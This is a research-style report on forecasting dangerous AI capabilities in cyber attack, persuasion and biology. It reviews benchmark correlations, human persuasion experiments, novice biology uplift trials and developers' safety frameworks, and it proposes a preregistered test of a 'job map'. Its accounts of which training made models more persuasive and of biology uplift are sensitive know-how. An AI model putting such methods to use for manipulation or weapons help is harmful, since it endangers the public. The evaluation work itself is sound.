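| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get another model to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant simulated person into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Pose as a con artist and obtain a donation | −0.04 |
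| Convince another model of a false claim | −0.57 |

With only 15 models, a random ranking would produce a correlation of at least 0.50 in either direction about 6% of the time, so the sixth result is borderline. The seventh shows no sign of a relationship. The negative result for false claims mostly reflects propensity, because more capable models declined that task more often, either openly or by correcting the claim they were supposed to defend. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the attempts in which a model argued as asked, the more capable models ranked higher on this test too. A single general score may therefore predict the ability to deceive fairly well but not the test result.

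There appear to be no newer correlations of this kind for biology or cyber, though researchers have built suitable indexes. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI adds 34 cyber benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, uses the same method to combine several biology tests into a Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in scores over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones. Comparing these scores with the general index would show whether those exceptions are specific to biology or whether the newer models are smaller and weaker in general.

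High correlations still leave some variation unexplained. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. In the results of Ren and colleagues, general capability leaves 23% of the variation unexplained for biology, 26% for cyber and 34% for chemistry. Some of the remainder is noise, and some could be the specific spillover that a skill map would predict.

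### What the tests measure

Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and should agree less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. If a set of tests doesn't meet them, it is unclear whether they measure the ability they are named after.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both requirements with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Capability tests agreed with one another, but a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as closely as with another reasoning test. Safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in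 opposite orders.

Some safety tests turned out to follow general capability. One widely used test of bias asks questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the text says only that they both go to the gym. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other tests of bias.

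The format of a benchmark also mattered more than the concept it tested. When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the test, a shared concept no longer improved the prediction.

Most of these safety tests concern refusal, bias, privacy and similar behaviour, so the weak agreement may not extend to tests of what a model can do in biology or cyber attack. The effect of format is more likely to apply to those tests. WMDP and many of the general benchmarks that Ren and colleagues compared it with use multiple-choice questions. Part of the high correlation could come from skill at that format, since a model can guess some of the biology answers from the options alone.

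Written tests may also be poor measures of practical ability. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that a model's knowledge of security did not imply skill at attack or defence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written biology tasks may not predict results in a laboratory. The correlation of 0.86 for cyber therefore shows that factual knowledge about security rises with general capability, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability to carry out an intrusion does too.

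### Why correlation across models does not show transfer

A newer model usually has more computing power behind it, better data and more post-training of every kind, so it scores higher on almost everything. Krakauer notes that this inflates correlations between tests, because early models do badly on all of them and late models do well. In the same way, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. The inflation is greatest when the models span many years. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order.

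Scores in coding and in knowledge-heavy subjects generally rise together across models, but training experiments can contradict such correlations. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model on code alone, it got worse at knowledge-heavy subjects. The correlation describes what usually happens when developers improve everything, while transfer is the effect of changing one kind of training and keeping the rest the same.

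A map can look accurate for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator tests five successive models. As before, *R* measures how much related benign training each model has had, and *H* is its cyber score. All numbers are invented. The last two columns show the difference between each model's *R* and *H* and the values predicted by a straight line based on *G*.

| Model | *G* | *R* | *H* | *R* beyond prediction | *H* beyond prediction |
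|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 7 | 12 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | 120 | 26 | 19 | +6 | −1 |
| 3 | 130 | 30 | 28 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 140 | 34 | 39 | −6 | −1 |
| 5 | 150 | 53 | 52 | +3 | +2 |

The correlation between *R* and *H* is 0.95, but *R*, *H* and *G* all rise with every model. An evaluator who looked only at *R* and *H* would therefore overestimate how much related training adds to a forecast of cyber skill. The last two columns show the residuals, which are the differences left after subtracting the effect of *G*, and their correlation is exactly zero. Model 2 had much more related training than its general capability would suggest and model 4 had much less, yet both scored 1 point below the forecast. In the equation *H* = *a* + *bG* + *cR*, the estimate of *c* would be zero.

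If relatedness mattered, the residuals of *H* would follow those of *R*. For example, if the values in the last column were −1.5, +3, 0, −3 and +1.5, *c* would be 0.5, meaning each extra unit of related training would add half a point to the cyber score.

The persuasion tests provide a real example of agreement that disappears after this subtraction. The test with subjective claims and the test about eating less meat correlated at 0.56. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of capability, is

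(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)),

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with capability. Since 0.90 × 0.63 is 0.57, capability accounts for all of the agreement, and Dementaviciute and colleagues report a partial correlation of −0.01. Removing capability also revealed agreement that it had hidden. The false-claim test and the meat test went from −0.11 to 0.39. Before using persuasion as a single entry on a map, an evaluator should therefore check whether different tests of it still agree once capability has been subtracted.

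### The residuals a map has to explain

A map can improve on the general index only for models or dates where one hazard moved more than that index predicts. Epoch AI's domain indexes nearly provide these residuals. For example, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at maths than at other things. But Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indexes cannot show that cyber has been growing faster than everything else for years. They can show a sudden jump, or a family of models that becomes unusually good at one domain.

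Hazardous test scores have to be compared with the general index, because a hazardous skill can arrive earlier than expected when all other capabilities do too. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber skill over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the model's general capability also rose above the company's earlier trend, as measured by its own version of the Epoch index. Some of the extra cyber skill may therefore have been part of a general improvement. How much is uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely, and its estimate depended on which ones it included.

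Measurement error is a problem for any residual, because subtracting one uncertain number from another combines their errors. Suppose a model has a general index of 150, give or take 3, and a cyber index of 154, give or take 4. If the errors are independent, the difference is 4, give or take 5, which is compatible with no specific gain. Leading models' scores can also be too close to distinguish. On one biology test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the top five of 13 models scored within one percentage point of each other.

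Subtracting the general index can also remove some of the spillover an evaluator is looking for. The index includes several coding benchmarks, so heavy training on code raises *G* directly. If that training also improves cyber skill, the simple forecast will already predict part of the gain, and the map will look less useful than it is. An evaluator could repeat the analysis with an index that leaves out benchmarks of the benign skills in question.

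A few comparisons already resemble a residual test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a model built for code with open models of similar capability and found that it did no better on chemical and biological tests. This agrees with a map that puts coding far from biology, but one of the comparison models, Qwen3-Coder, also specialises in code, so the contrast in training was limited.

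The Claude models that stood out on Epoch AI's second component offer a more promising test of whether coding practice also improves cyberattack skills. If it does, their cyber scores should be higher than their general index implies, and higher than those of equally capable models from developers with other priorities. Much of this comparison is possible now because Epoch AI publishes the cyber results behind its index. Higher scores alone would not show that coding practice was the cause, because direct training on security would also produce them.

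## Trials with people: persuasion and help with biology

Evaluators can test a model's skill at cyber attack using only computers. In persuasion and biology, the harm depends on a person, who either changes their mind or does dangerous work with the model's help. Testing the model alone doesn't show how that person responds, so researchers run experiments with people. An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. A persuasion experiment compares the opinions of people who encountered a persuasive model with those of a control group that did not.

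### Size, training and instructions

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 test of whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words each on ten American policy questions. Nearly 26,000 American adults each read one message or none, then reported their opinion. The researchers gave the 22 downloadable models the same general training in following instructions so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison.

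A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly as size increased. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models in the test. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with a hundred times the parameters assumed for those two would move opinion by only another 1.25 points.

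The larger models' advantage mostly disappeared, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers adjusted for basic task completion. They gave each message one point for being readable, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. The leading models already had perfect scores, so further growth could make them little more persuasive by improving task completion. The analysis was exploratory, however, and task completion may only be correlated with some other quality that makes messages persuasive.

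Conversation is more persuasive than a single message. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. The table shows how much various changes added to that effect.

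| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times as much training compute, identical post-training | 1.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, developers' finished models | 0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) |
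| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

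### Which training made the models more persuasive?

Lack of general competence is a good explanation for why the weakest models fail to persuade people. A model that can't stay on topic won't persuade anyone, and almost any training that corrects this will help. General competence explains less of the difference between stronger models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, yet the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either. Among models post-trained by their developers, the gain in persuasiveness from ten times as much compute was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

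Training aimed at persuasion can work, depending on the method. Models trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not improve detectably, but using a reward model to choose replies by their predicted effect on opinion did help. Imitating sales calls therefore seems unlikely to add more than imitating those conversations did. The reward model's success also weakens the argument that persuasion will lag because no program can grade it, since anyone who can pay tens of thousands of people to report their opinions can build a grader.

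The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to showing spillover. They are thought to be the same size, and nothing indicates that OpenAI was trying to make the newer one better at political argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what the extra training contained, so they could not attribute the gain to training in sales, writing or any other kind of work.

When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use a canvassing technique built on sympathetic listening, worked less well than simply telling it to persuade. The benign skill most closely related to persuasion may therefore be assembling evidence quickly,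 as a researcher or speechwriter does, rather than sales technique.

Some of the gain may reflect propensity instead of skill, because the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points.

The experiment with written messages included a small controlled test of whether the content of benign training matters. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on three different collections of general instructions and compared them with the version that Meta, the model's developer, had trained. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness. However, none of the collections specialised in sales or persuasive writing, and the pilot could have missed small differences. So these experiments do not directly support spillover from sales work, but they do not rule it out.

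### Models against professional persuaders

If persuasion depended on skills from particular jobs, people in those jobs should be hard for AI models to out-persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people changed British adults' opinions in typed conversations. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

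| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than members of the public selected through a tournament. In this study, occupation predicted persuasiveness poorly even among people, although typing to strangers may not use all the skills canvassers learn. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople.

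Much of the AI models' lead came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the lead fell to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Any chatbot can write quickly, whatever benign work it has practised, so a map of job skills could not explain why models beat people. At best, it could help explain why one model is more persuasive than another.

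The advantage also held when participants could donate real money. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to a charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

The effects faded, however. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Lasting influence may therefore require repeated contact, and access to people is a serious limit on persuasion. The participants had agreed to join a paid study, and the opinion conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A covert campaign would have to get past the checks on messaging platforms and hold the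 attention of people who had not agreed to listen.

### Tests that rank models differently

Forecasting persuasion also requires agreement on what to measure. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that scores on some persuasion tests follow general capability, while scores on others don't. They took their nine tests from separate publications. No people took part, and in seven of the tests another language model played the person to be persuaded. The researchers set aside one test, in which a model defends a wrong answer in a group debate, because its results were unreliable.

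The other eight tests were only weakly correlated. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25, and correcting for measurement noise raised it only to 0.29. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first on at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but zero among the five frontier models. Although five models is a small sample, the pattern suggests that the tests give consistent results about which models are weak, but not about which strong model is the most persuasive.

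Refusals account for some of the disagreement. Excluding them raised the average from 0.25 to 0.34. This adjustment misses indirect refusals, which were common in the false-claim test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the claim instead of arguing for it in 64% of its attempts. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

The type of task may matter too. Five tests of open argument correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.56, while three tests of manipulation hardly correlated, at 0.03. With so few tests, this grouping could be due to chance. Results can conflict even within a single test. In the one about eating less meat, the rankings from two simulated people correlated at −0.30.

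Disagreement between tests limits how useful a forecast can be. Suppose a map predicts models' scores on one test with a correlation of 0.8, and that test correlates with a second at 0.25. If the map contains no other information about the second test, its predictions should correlate with those scores at about 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. A forecast of a rise in "persuasion" that doesn't name a test could be right on one test and wrong on another, and nobody could tell whether the error came from the map or the choice of test.

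### Written work in biology

In biology, models have the largest effects when people use them for written and computer-based work, such as answering questions and writing plans, rather than for physical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

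The models often did better alone than when novices used them. An uplift trial therefore measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and a gain in capability may not show up if users ignore or misunderstand good advice.

Writing a complete plan takes more than answering separate questions, and the evidence of uplift is weaker for complete plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for Amazon in which more than 500 people with little relevant education wrote plans for attacks. Each person planned an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools such as a search engine, and some began with public tools and then revised their plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing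 which had involved a model.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved some aspect of the plans by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement was significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The model's instructions reached expert level in 19% of the biological plans and 68% of the radiological ones. A small benefit in biology could have fallen below this standard, but the contrast is still informative because the same model helped much more in one field than in the other.

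More expert participants do benefit. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders looked for 18 critical errors, each enough to make the work fail. The group with Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group with only the internet, though every protocol had at least one critical error. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the group with the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the group with the still older Opus 4.5. Progress was uneven, since the Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, but each group had only 10 to 12 members and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over more days.

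That last result may be less reassuring than it seems, because protocols, like exploits, can improve gradually and then suddenly start to work. If each of the 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, a protocol would have a 0.03% chance of containing no errors when the average was 6.6. An average of 4.3 would raise that chance to 0.7%, and an average of 1.8, the level that Anthropic considers notable, to 15%. Real errors are probably not independent, so these figures are a rough guide.

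A more recent trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* from November 2026, gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan with one of two models, Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial had no group working without a model, so it can't measure how much either model helped.

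### Work at the bench

Gains in practical work have been much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. All had the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

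Only 5.2% of the people with access to models completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with slightly lower success or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a fourfold gain.

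People with models did get further. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than people without models, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. But over the eight weeks they came to believe less that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Before the results were known, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the central tasks, much more than actually did. Anyone who relied on the models' test scores could also have overestimated the results.

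*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Still, the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is too large to ignore. Both trials used models from mid-2025, so general progress in AI cannot explain the gap.

Poor technique alone does not explain the result. Suppose success requires both a good plan and good technique, and the two are independent. If a model made a good plan four times as likely, success would also become four times as likely, however poor the technique. The laboratory result makes a fourfold increase in success improbable. A better explanation is that most novices were not held back by a lack of the knowledge that written tests measure. The internet group could often find adequate instructions in videos, and better answers to hard questions could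 not make up for a lack of practice.

General progress in AI has probably improved written work in biology, since newer models usually score higher on biology tests and Mythos Preview's users made fewer critical errors than users of either older model. It is unclear whether it has also improved laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested models from only one period. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through, but the trial was not designed to separate its effect. Showing a trend would require having people do the same practical tasks with models from different years.

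### What a map of jobs would have predicted

A map could have predicted the difference between written and practical biology only if it had separated desk work from a laboratory technician's work. It would then have correctly ranked desk work ahead of lab work, because models are trained mostly on text and code.

Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 looks much larger at writing exploits than at helping with biology protocols, though the comparison is rough because the two tests use very different units. A map that places coding close to cyber attack and far from biology would have predicted this, but so would a forecast based on how easily results can be checked.

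Dividing biology into desk work and bench work does not fully explain the laboratory results. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, a hands-on task that people usually learn from a mentor, and they could give clear step-by-step instructions for it. In that task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Models helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and materials, which is desk work. They often suggested the wrong ones. Because the models made these errors, newer models are more likely to improve success at assembling DNA than at tasks where the main obstacle is the novice's technique.

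## How an evaluator could build, test and use such a map

### What prompts a hazard test today

Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial on every model, so they need rules for deciding which models to examine closely. Most of these rules depend on a model's size, its general ability or the time since its last review, and few depend on its training data.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 guide from the Frontier Model Forum, describes practice among the large AI companies in this industry body. A company may exempt models from assessment if their training used less than a set amount of computation, though the guide makes an exception for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Above that minimum, research and testing staff look for training runs that could produce a large jump in ability. They consider whether the model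 will be a major launch, whether it uses better algorithms, what kinds of input it accepts and how much computing power it needs. Companies usually also exempt models they expect to score well below the frontier on general tests.

Some companies also watch leading indicators, which are easy to run during training and might reveal a jump in capability early. These include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict what a better benchmark score means for real-world ability, but it considers a sharp break from earlier models informative. Its later report on cyber risk comes closer to a capability map. There, the Forum suggests linking each threat to relevant benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repair.

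Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar rule covers models it uses only internally, if they pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. None of these triggers depends on the tasks a model was trained on. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, so neither cyber attack nor persuasion has its own threshold.

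OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyber attack, but the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of it, to be handled through rules on model behaviour and product use. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations.

These company documents now have legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the one it wrote to meet this requirement. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to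 $1 million each time they violate it. A developer could be fined for ignoring a trigger based on training content only if it had written that trigger into its own framework.

One template does contain such a trigger. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* has developers check that their models are not "specially trained on biological data" to a greater extent than a typical language model. If they are, stricter measures apply. Like the exception for biological sequences, this rule concerns data from the same field as the hazard. It would flag a model built to design proteins but miss a rise in cyber skill after training on spreadsheets.

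The newest proposals also pay little attention to the choice of training tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when developers choose particular kinds of tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pre-trained models could already become a superhuman AI researcher with further post-training.

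### The missing test

A capability map could add training content to these rules, but only if it forecasts well. To test this, an evaluator has to commit to a forecast before anyone knows the results.

The evaluator first fixes the map by recording the list of benign jobs, the lawful stand-in for each hazard, the relatedness scores, the formula and the standard for success in a dated file. The Frontier Model Forum describes such preregistration as optional and sometimes undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only after it has begun. An evaluator who corrects such a flaw can still report the result of the original plan beside the corrected one.

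During post-training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which tasks the model practised between them. The evaluator runs the benign tests on each checkpoint and uses the gains to predict the gain on every hazard test. A different team then runs the hazard tests. This procedure tests whether the map can predict hazardous gains from known benign ones. A forecast made before training would be harder, because the evaluator would also have to predict the benign gains and the general index. The recent trend is a simple starting point for predicting the index. Epoch AI puts that trend at 14 points a year for the leading models since September 2024, or about 3.5 points a quarter.

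Developers may refuse to disclose which tasks their models were trained on. Casper and colleagues note that the documents published with models often omit even how much data the developer filtered out, and Anthropic's policy lets it redact its training methods from public risk reports. The forecasting formula partly avoids this problem because it uses gains on benign tests, which anyone with access to two versions of a model can measure. But without the training record, an outsider cannot tell spillover from direct training on security work. An auditor bound to confidentiality could check the record, or the developer could disclose only rough shares, such as 40% coding and 20% office work. The first option has some precedent. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, although the policy requires such a review only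 in limited circumstances.

Failing to draw out a model's full ability, known as weak elicitation, can also spoil the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions of a model that rarely refuse and working with the post-training staff, who know how to get the best from it. For this experiment, every checkpoint also needs the same tools, time and number of attempts. Suppose one checkpoint scores 20 on a cyber test and the next scores 30, but the testers found a better prompt in between. If the older checkpoint scores 27 with the new prompt, training accounts for only 3 of the 10 points. Even careful prompting may leave some ability hidden. *Cyber-Zero* found that a little security training removed most of its small models' deficit. The evaluator could therefore give a copy of each checkpoint the same brief hazard training and test it again.

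### Four forecasts

The evaluator compares four ways to predict Δ*H*, the gain on a hazard test, from Δ*G*, the gain in the general index.

| Forecast | Formula | Source of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Index alone | Δ*H* = *a* + *b*Δ*G* | None |
| Index and job map | Δ*H* = *a* + *b*Δ*G* + *cR* | Relatedness between jobs |
| Index and measured transfer | Δ*H* = *a* + *b*Δ*G* + *cR* | Training experiments |
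| Index and shuffled maps | Δ*H* = *a* + *b*Δ*G* + *cR* | Job scores in random order |

The evaluator puts the hazard test scores on a common scale, then fits a separate *a* and *b* for each test and one *c* shared by all of them. With only a few checkpoints, a separate *c* for each test would mostly fit noise.

For the first forecast, an evaluator could copy the approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which compares six ways to predict how well models do as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the first principal component of many benchmarks, and then use it to predict the score. The paper evaluates the methods by backtesting, which means fitting a method to older models and checking its predictions for later ones.

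Backtesting takes few resources, so an evaluator should try it on a job map first. But it cannot replace the frozen forecast, because anyone who builds a map today knows that models good at coding became good at cyber attacks, and this knowledge could influence which stand-ins and weights they choose.

For the third forecast, the evaluator trains copies of a small model, each on one kind of benign work, and runs the hazard tests on every copy. The evaluator then uses the measured changes in test results instead of the relatedness scores. These changes can be negative, unlike the job scores, but they may not hold for a larger model or for a mixture of tasks.

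The shuffled maps serve as a control, like the random matrices that Li and Neffke used for cities. For each hazard, a computer randomly reassigns the relatedness scores among the benign jobs a thousand times. In one shuffle, the statistician might get the software developer's 0.8. If the real map does no better than most of the shuffled ones, any advantage over the index alone comes from measuring how much the model improved at benign work in general, not from the links between particular jobs and hazards.

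The training runs also have to differ in content. If every run used the same mixture, *R* would rise in step with *G*, and no analysis could separate their effects.

### Why 180 results are not 180 observations

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator studies four training runs, which emphasise coding, office work, science and customer support. Each run has a starting model and three later checkpoints, which makes 12 later checkpoints. The evaluator runs 15 hazard tests, five for each of three hazards, on the starting models and the later checkpoints. This gives 180 gains to compare with the forecasts.

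Those results overlap heavily. If one checkpoint is unusually good at following instructions, it may beat the forecast on most of the 15 tests at once. For an average over equal groups, the effective number of independent observations is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the total number of results, *m* is the number from each checkpoint, and ρ is the correlation between the forecast errors of two tests on the same checkpoint. With *n* = 180, *m* = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the answer is 180/8, or 22.5. More tests would hardly help. Even with a thousand tests per checkpoint, the effective number would stay below 24.

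The true number is probably even smaller, because the three checkpoints in a run share a starting model and a training method. Successive gains also share a measurement, so if a checkpoint scores too high by luck, the gain before it looks too large and the gain after it too small. And if each hazard's five tests share one stand-in, the map produces only 36 different values of *R*, not 180 separate predictions.

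The evaluator should therefore hold out a whole run at a time, estimating the coefficients from three runs and predicting the fourth. Holding out 18 results at random would be too easy, because the equation would already have seen other tests of the same checkpoints. The average errors might look like this:

| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 6.0 |
| Index and job map | 5.4 |
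| Index and measured transfer | 4.8 |
| Index and shuffled maps (median) | 6.1 |

A reasonable standard to write into the frozen file would be that the map's error is at least 10% lower than the error of the index alone, and lower than the error of at least 95% of the shuffled maps. The job map only just meets the first condition. The evaluator should also check whether the map more often identifies the hazard that will rise most, because a smaller average error helps little if the evaluator would still run the tests in the same order.

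Four runs are too few to show whether the job map is better than the index alone. If the two were equally good, the map would still beat the index in all four runs one time in 16 by chance. With eight runs, it would win at least seven only 3.5% of the time. Eight separate runs of a frontier model would be very expensive, so the first trial would probably use small open models, followed by one or two runs at a developer to see whether the result holds.

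In this example, measured transfer predicts better than the job map, so an evaluator who has the resources for the training experiments should run them. The job map might still help the evaluator choose which experiments to run first.

### Deciding which tests to run

The most obvious use for a map that passed its tests is deciding the order in which to evaluate a model for different hazards. The Frontier Model Forum says that automated benchmark comparisons take days, while closer tests of a model near a dangerous threshold can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if something turns up. A developer can run the quick tests for every hazard and use the map to decide which slow tests to run first. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, called for research on using cheap evaluations to decide when to run costly ones.

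To see how the costs matter, suppose that a thorough biology test costs $200,000, including the delay, and that missing a dangerous gain causes $100 million of harm on average. The test finds such a gain 80% of the time, and the developer can then prevent the harm. (Again, the numbers are invented.) The test is worth running if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a dangerous gain, *d* is the chance that the test finds it, *L* is the harm from missing it, and *C* is the cost of the test. The two sides are equal when *p* = 0.2/(0.8 × 100), or 0.25%. A needless test is so cheap next to a missed hazard that a developer should test even if 399 tests in 400 will find nothing.

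The evaluator estimates *p* at 4% from the general index. But the training consisted mostly of coding, so the map gives biology a low score. How far that should reduce *p* depends on how often dangerous gains have come with low scores in the past. Suppose half of all harmless cases had low scores, and there have been three dangerous gains, none with a low score. Three cases are too few to show that this never happens, so the evaluator uses Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples. It adds one imaginary case of each kind, which puts the chance of a low score, given a dangerous gain, at one in five. A low score is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely with a dangerous gain as without one. The odds of a dangerous gain fall from 1:24 to 1:60, and *p* falls to 1.6%.

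That is still more than six times the break-even point, so the evaluator should run the test. By the same calculation, a low score would justify skipping the test only if the developer had already recorded at least 32 dangerous gains and none of them had a low score. No developer is likely to have such a record.

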